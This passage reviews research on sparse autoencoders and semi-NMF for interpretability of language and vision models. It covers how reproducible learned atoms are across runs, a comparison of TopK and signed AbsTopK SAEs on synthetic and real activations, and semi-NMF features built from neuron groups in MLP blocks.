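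These figures are compatible with the 42%. Peng and colleagues didn't also require the encoder vectors to match, and a larger SAE has more candidates for each match. Frequent features were also more likely to persist, as their theory predicts, and a small dictionary contains mostly frequent features. Their test shows that many atoms persist when the dictionary size changes, but it doesn't measure how well two runs of the same size agree.

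SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. Principal component analysis, applied to the same collections, gave directions that mostly had no match. SAE atoms are therefore not just accidents of the training data, even if many change from run to run.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstruct the data about equally well may still learn different atoms. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with little data. But in one of their tests, on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the atoms closely matched the reference after 5 million vectors, and 29% after 50 million.

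Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and others, which found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. This pattern would arise if each run yielded the same subspaces but different atoms within them, much as an invertible matrix Q mixes the atoms of a factorization.

### TopK against AbsTopK

Nelson and colleagues compared ordinary TopK SAEs with the signed version, AbsTopK. They trained several SAEs of each kind with different seeds, matched the atoms of each pair of SAEs, and averaged the absolute cosine similarities between matched atoms. They also aligned the latents in the same way and measured the overlap of the active sets, which is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

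Every SAE had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active latents per data point. Two of the data sets were synthetic, with true atoms that either pointed in random directions or formed clusters. The others were activations of Pythia-160M and of DINOv2, a vision model. In each cell, the first number is for TopK and the second for AbsTopK:

| Data | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active sets | Reconstruction error |
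|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | 0.606 → 0.935 | 0.113 → 0.487 | 0.447 → 0.318 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | 0.633 → 0.804 | 0.149 → 0.393 | 0.357 → 0.303 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.813 → 0.873 | 0.398 → 0.631 | 0.166 → 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | 0.836 → 0.862 | 0.519 → 0.524 | 0.217 → 0.235 |

Signed latents made the atoms more reproducible on all four data sets, but the gain was much smaller on real activations. For Pythia-160M, two TopK SAEs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents, compared with 31 for AbsTopK. For DINOv2, both methods shared about 27. AbsTopK reconstructed the synthetic data better than TopK did, but the real activations worse.

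*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns against attributing a difference between SAEs to their designs when the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The DINOv2 overlaps, 0.519 and 0.524, are too close to support a conclusion unless we know that variation.

On the synthetic data with random atoms, the AbsTopK dictionaries nearly agreed, but the active sets overlapped by less than half. Nelson and colleagues then discarded the encoders and computed new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one atom at a time and refits the coefficients. The overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

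For TopK dictionaries, the same procedure raised the overlap only from 0.113 to 0.172. But this test can understate how well two nonnegative SAEs agree, because orthogonal matching pursuit normally allows negative coefficients. If a dictionary contains both w and −w, the algorithm can use either atom for the same data point.

Nelson and colleagues also gave the signed SAE a penalty that discourages overlapping atoms and an encoder that refines its code in five steps. On the synthetic data with random atoms, these changes nearly eliminated the reconstruction error and raised the similarity of matched atoms to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, they reduced the error to 0.148, but the similarity fell to 0.797, below that of plain TopK. Neither signed latents nor lower reconstruction error is therefore enough to make SAEs stable on real activations.

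### Was the comparison fair?

The synthetic data favored AbsTopK. To make each code, Nelson and colleagues drew a normally distributed coefficient for every true atom and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so about half of those kept were negative. By the splitting argument from the previous section, a nonnegative SAE needs two opposite atoms for each true one, or 8,192 in all, but it had only 4,096.

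This shortage alone could explain the nonnegative codes' low similarity. Suppose each run perfectly learned both directions of 2,048 true atoms, chosen at random. Two runs would have about half their atoms in common. The other half would be nearly perpendicular to their partners, with cosines of about 0.1, so the average similarity would be about 0.55. The measured value was 0.606. Trained SAEs need not learn atoms this way.

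A fair test would give each model as many atoms as the true codes require:

| True codes | Atoms for a nonnegative SAE | Atoms for a signed SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative, with 4,096 true atoms | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Signed, with 4,096 true atoms | 8,192 | 4,096 |

A test with nonnegative true codes would be more informative, because both SAEs could then represent the data with the same number of atoms, and only one would have the constraint built in. If the nonnegative SAE recovered the true atoms more reliably, the constraint would add something that sparsity doesn't provide. The theorems suggest that the difference would be small, but they have little bearing on how training behaves.

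Nobody knows whether the true codes behind real activations are signed, but experiments can match the capacity of the models. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers trained AbsTopK on language-model activations at full width and at half width, with 16,384 atoms. They also trained Gated SAEs, a standard design with nonnegative latents, at both widths, so a signed dictionary can be compared with a nonnegative one twice as large. The encoders differed too, so the researchers advise reading the results as comparisons of complete training recipes. The comparison also can't show which dictionary is closer to the true one.

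Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less with each other, so doubling the nonnegative dictionary complicates measuring stability. A complete experiment would therefore report results at both equal width and equal capacity.

### Axes with two ends

Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts are axes with two ends. As an example, they show an AbsTopK latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

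This example shows that one signed latent can cover both ends of an axis, but it doesn't show how many features are like this. One could estimate the number by counting the atoms in a trained TopK dictionary that have a nearly opposite partner. One could also count how often each AbsTopK latent is negative, since allowing both signs doesn't help if a latent almost always has the same one.

Their reconstruction results also favor signed latents. They trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on four language models, with 16 times as many atoms as dimensions. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity and usually did the least damage to the language model's predictions when its reconstructions replaced the original activations. But the dictionaries had equal numbers of atoms, so AbsTopK again had twice as many directions available. The results show that signed latents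 use a given number of atoms more efficiently, which is useful in itself, but they don't show that the recovered features are closer to the true ones.

Puzzlingly, Nelson and colleagues found the opposite on real activations, where signed codes fit worse. With the same dictionary and the same limit k, the best signed code fits at least as well as the best nonnegative code, because signed codes include the nonnegative ones. The worse fit must therefore come from the encoder or from training. One possible reason is that AbsTopK selects latents with large negative inputs, which TopK ignores, so an AbsTopK encoder must keep the input for an absent feature close to zero, while a TopK encoder only has to keep it low. Nelson and colleagues suggest differences in the training procedure as the cause.

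### Features with only one end

Many features seem to have no opposite. Peng and colleagues treat a latent as the degree to which a concept is present, for example how much a text discusses cats or whether it mentions the tennis player Novak Djokovic. Zero then means the concept is absent, and a negative value has no clear meaning.

Nonnegative latents can also represent pairs that are only roughly opposite. If the directions for two contrasting concepts are 150 degrees apart, a nonnegative SAE can learn both by using two atoms, while a single signed latent can only represent them as exactly opposite.

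The meaning of zero matters when researchers remove a concept by setting its latent to zero. Nelson and colleagues tested whether doing this stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.381 and AbsTopK scored 0.330. They suggest that the test may favor TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means the concept is absent. However, Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK beat TopK on the same kind of test in all four of their models, so the evidence doesn't settle which kind of latent is better for removing concepts.

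### Semi-NMF on a language model's neurons

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF, without an encoder, to the activations of neurons in language models' multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. These blocks process each token separately, and each column of X contains the activations of one block's neurons for one token. The activations can be negative, so ordinary NMF cannot be used. In the factorization X ≈ WH, each atom is a pattern of neurons, and its row of H gives how strongly the pattern occurs in each token.

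They started from random matrices and used the algorithm of Ding and his coauthors, with 100 to 400 atoms. To make each atom depend on a small group of neurons, they kept a fixed percentage of its entries, the largest in absolute value, and set the rest to zero. The method imposes sparsity on the dictionary, whereas an SAE imposes it on the codes.

Shafran and colleagues compared the atoms with two kinds of SAE features. One came from large public SAEs trained on the output of the MLP blocks. The other came from small SAEs trained on the same activations as the semi-NMF, with the same number of features. The first test had three steps:

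1. A language model describes what the inputs that most strongly activate a feature have in common.
2. It writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones.
3. The feature passes if the network's activations resemble it more in the fitting sentences than in the neutral ones.

More than three quarters of the semi-NMF atoms passed. Their scores were similar to those of the public SAEs and better than those of the small SAEs.

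In the second test, Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that." Another language model then judged whether the text expressed the intended concept and remained fluent. Semi-NMF did better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and it often matched or beat a method that computes a direction from labeled examples. For each feature, they tried both the atom and its negative and kept the better result, so this test did not rely on the sign that the nonnegative codes had fixed.

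These results support semi-NMF as a way to find useful features, but they don't isolate the effect of nonnegativity, because the SAEs had nonnegative codes too. The methods also differ in how they are trained and where they impose sparsity. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 atoms and leave open whether the method works with thousands.

The small dictionary has a theoretical advantage, because a few hundred atoms in a space of thousands of neurons can be linearly independent, as the minimum-volume theorem requires. But Shafran and colleagues don't minimize volume, so the usual ambiguity of semi-NMF remains, and w₂ − εw₁ can replace an atom w₂.

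Their limit on the number of neurons per atom can block this change. If the two atoms use different neurons, w₂ − εw₁ normally has more nonzero entries than the limit allows. Zeros in the dictionary then restrict the alternatives, as they do in NMF. The limit is less effective when the atoms share most of their neurons, because w₂ − εw₁ then has only a few nonzero entries too many, and setting those to zero changes the fit very little.

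Related concepts share neurons. In GPT-2, an older language model, Shafran and colleagues found that the atoms for the seven days of the week had a common core of neurons. Amplifying this core made all seven names more likely, while amplifying the neurons specific to one day favored that day. Although these neurons affect the model's output, other ways of dividing the core among the seven atoms might fit the activations about as well.

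Repeated runs could show whether this happens, and they would take little compute with so few atoms. Shafran and colleagues compare several ways of initializing the algorithm, but they don't report in their main results whether different runs return the same atoms.
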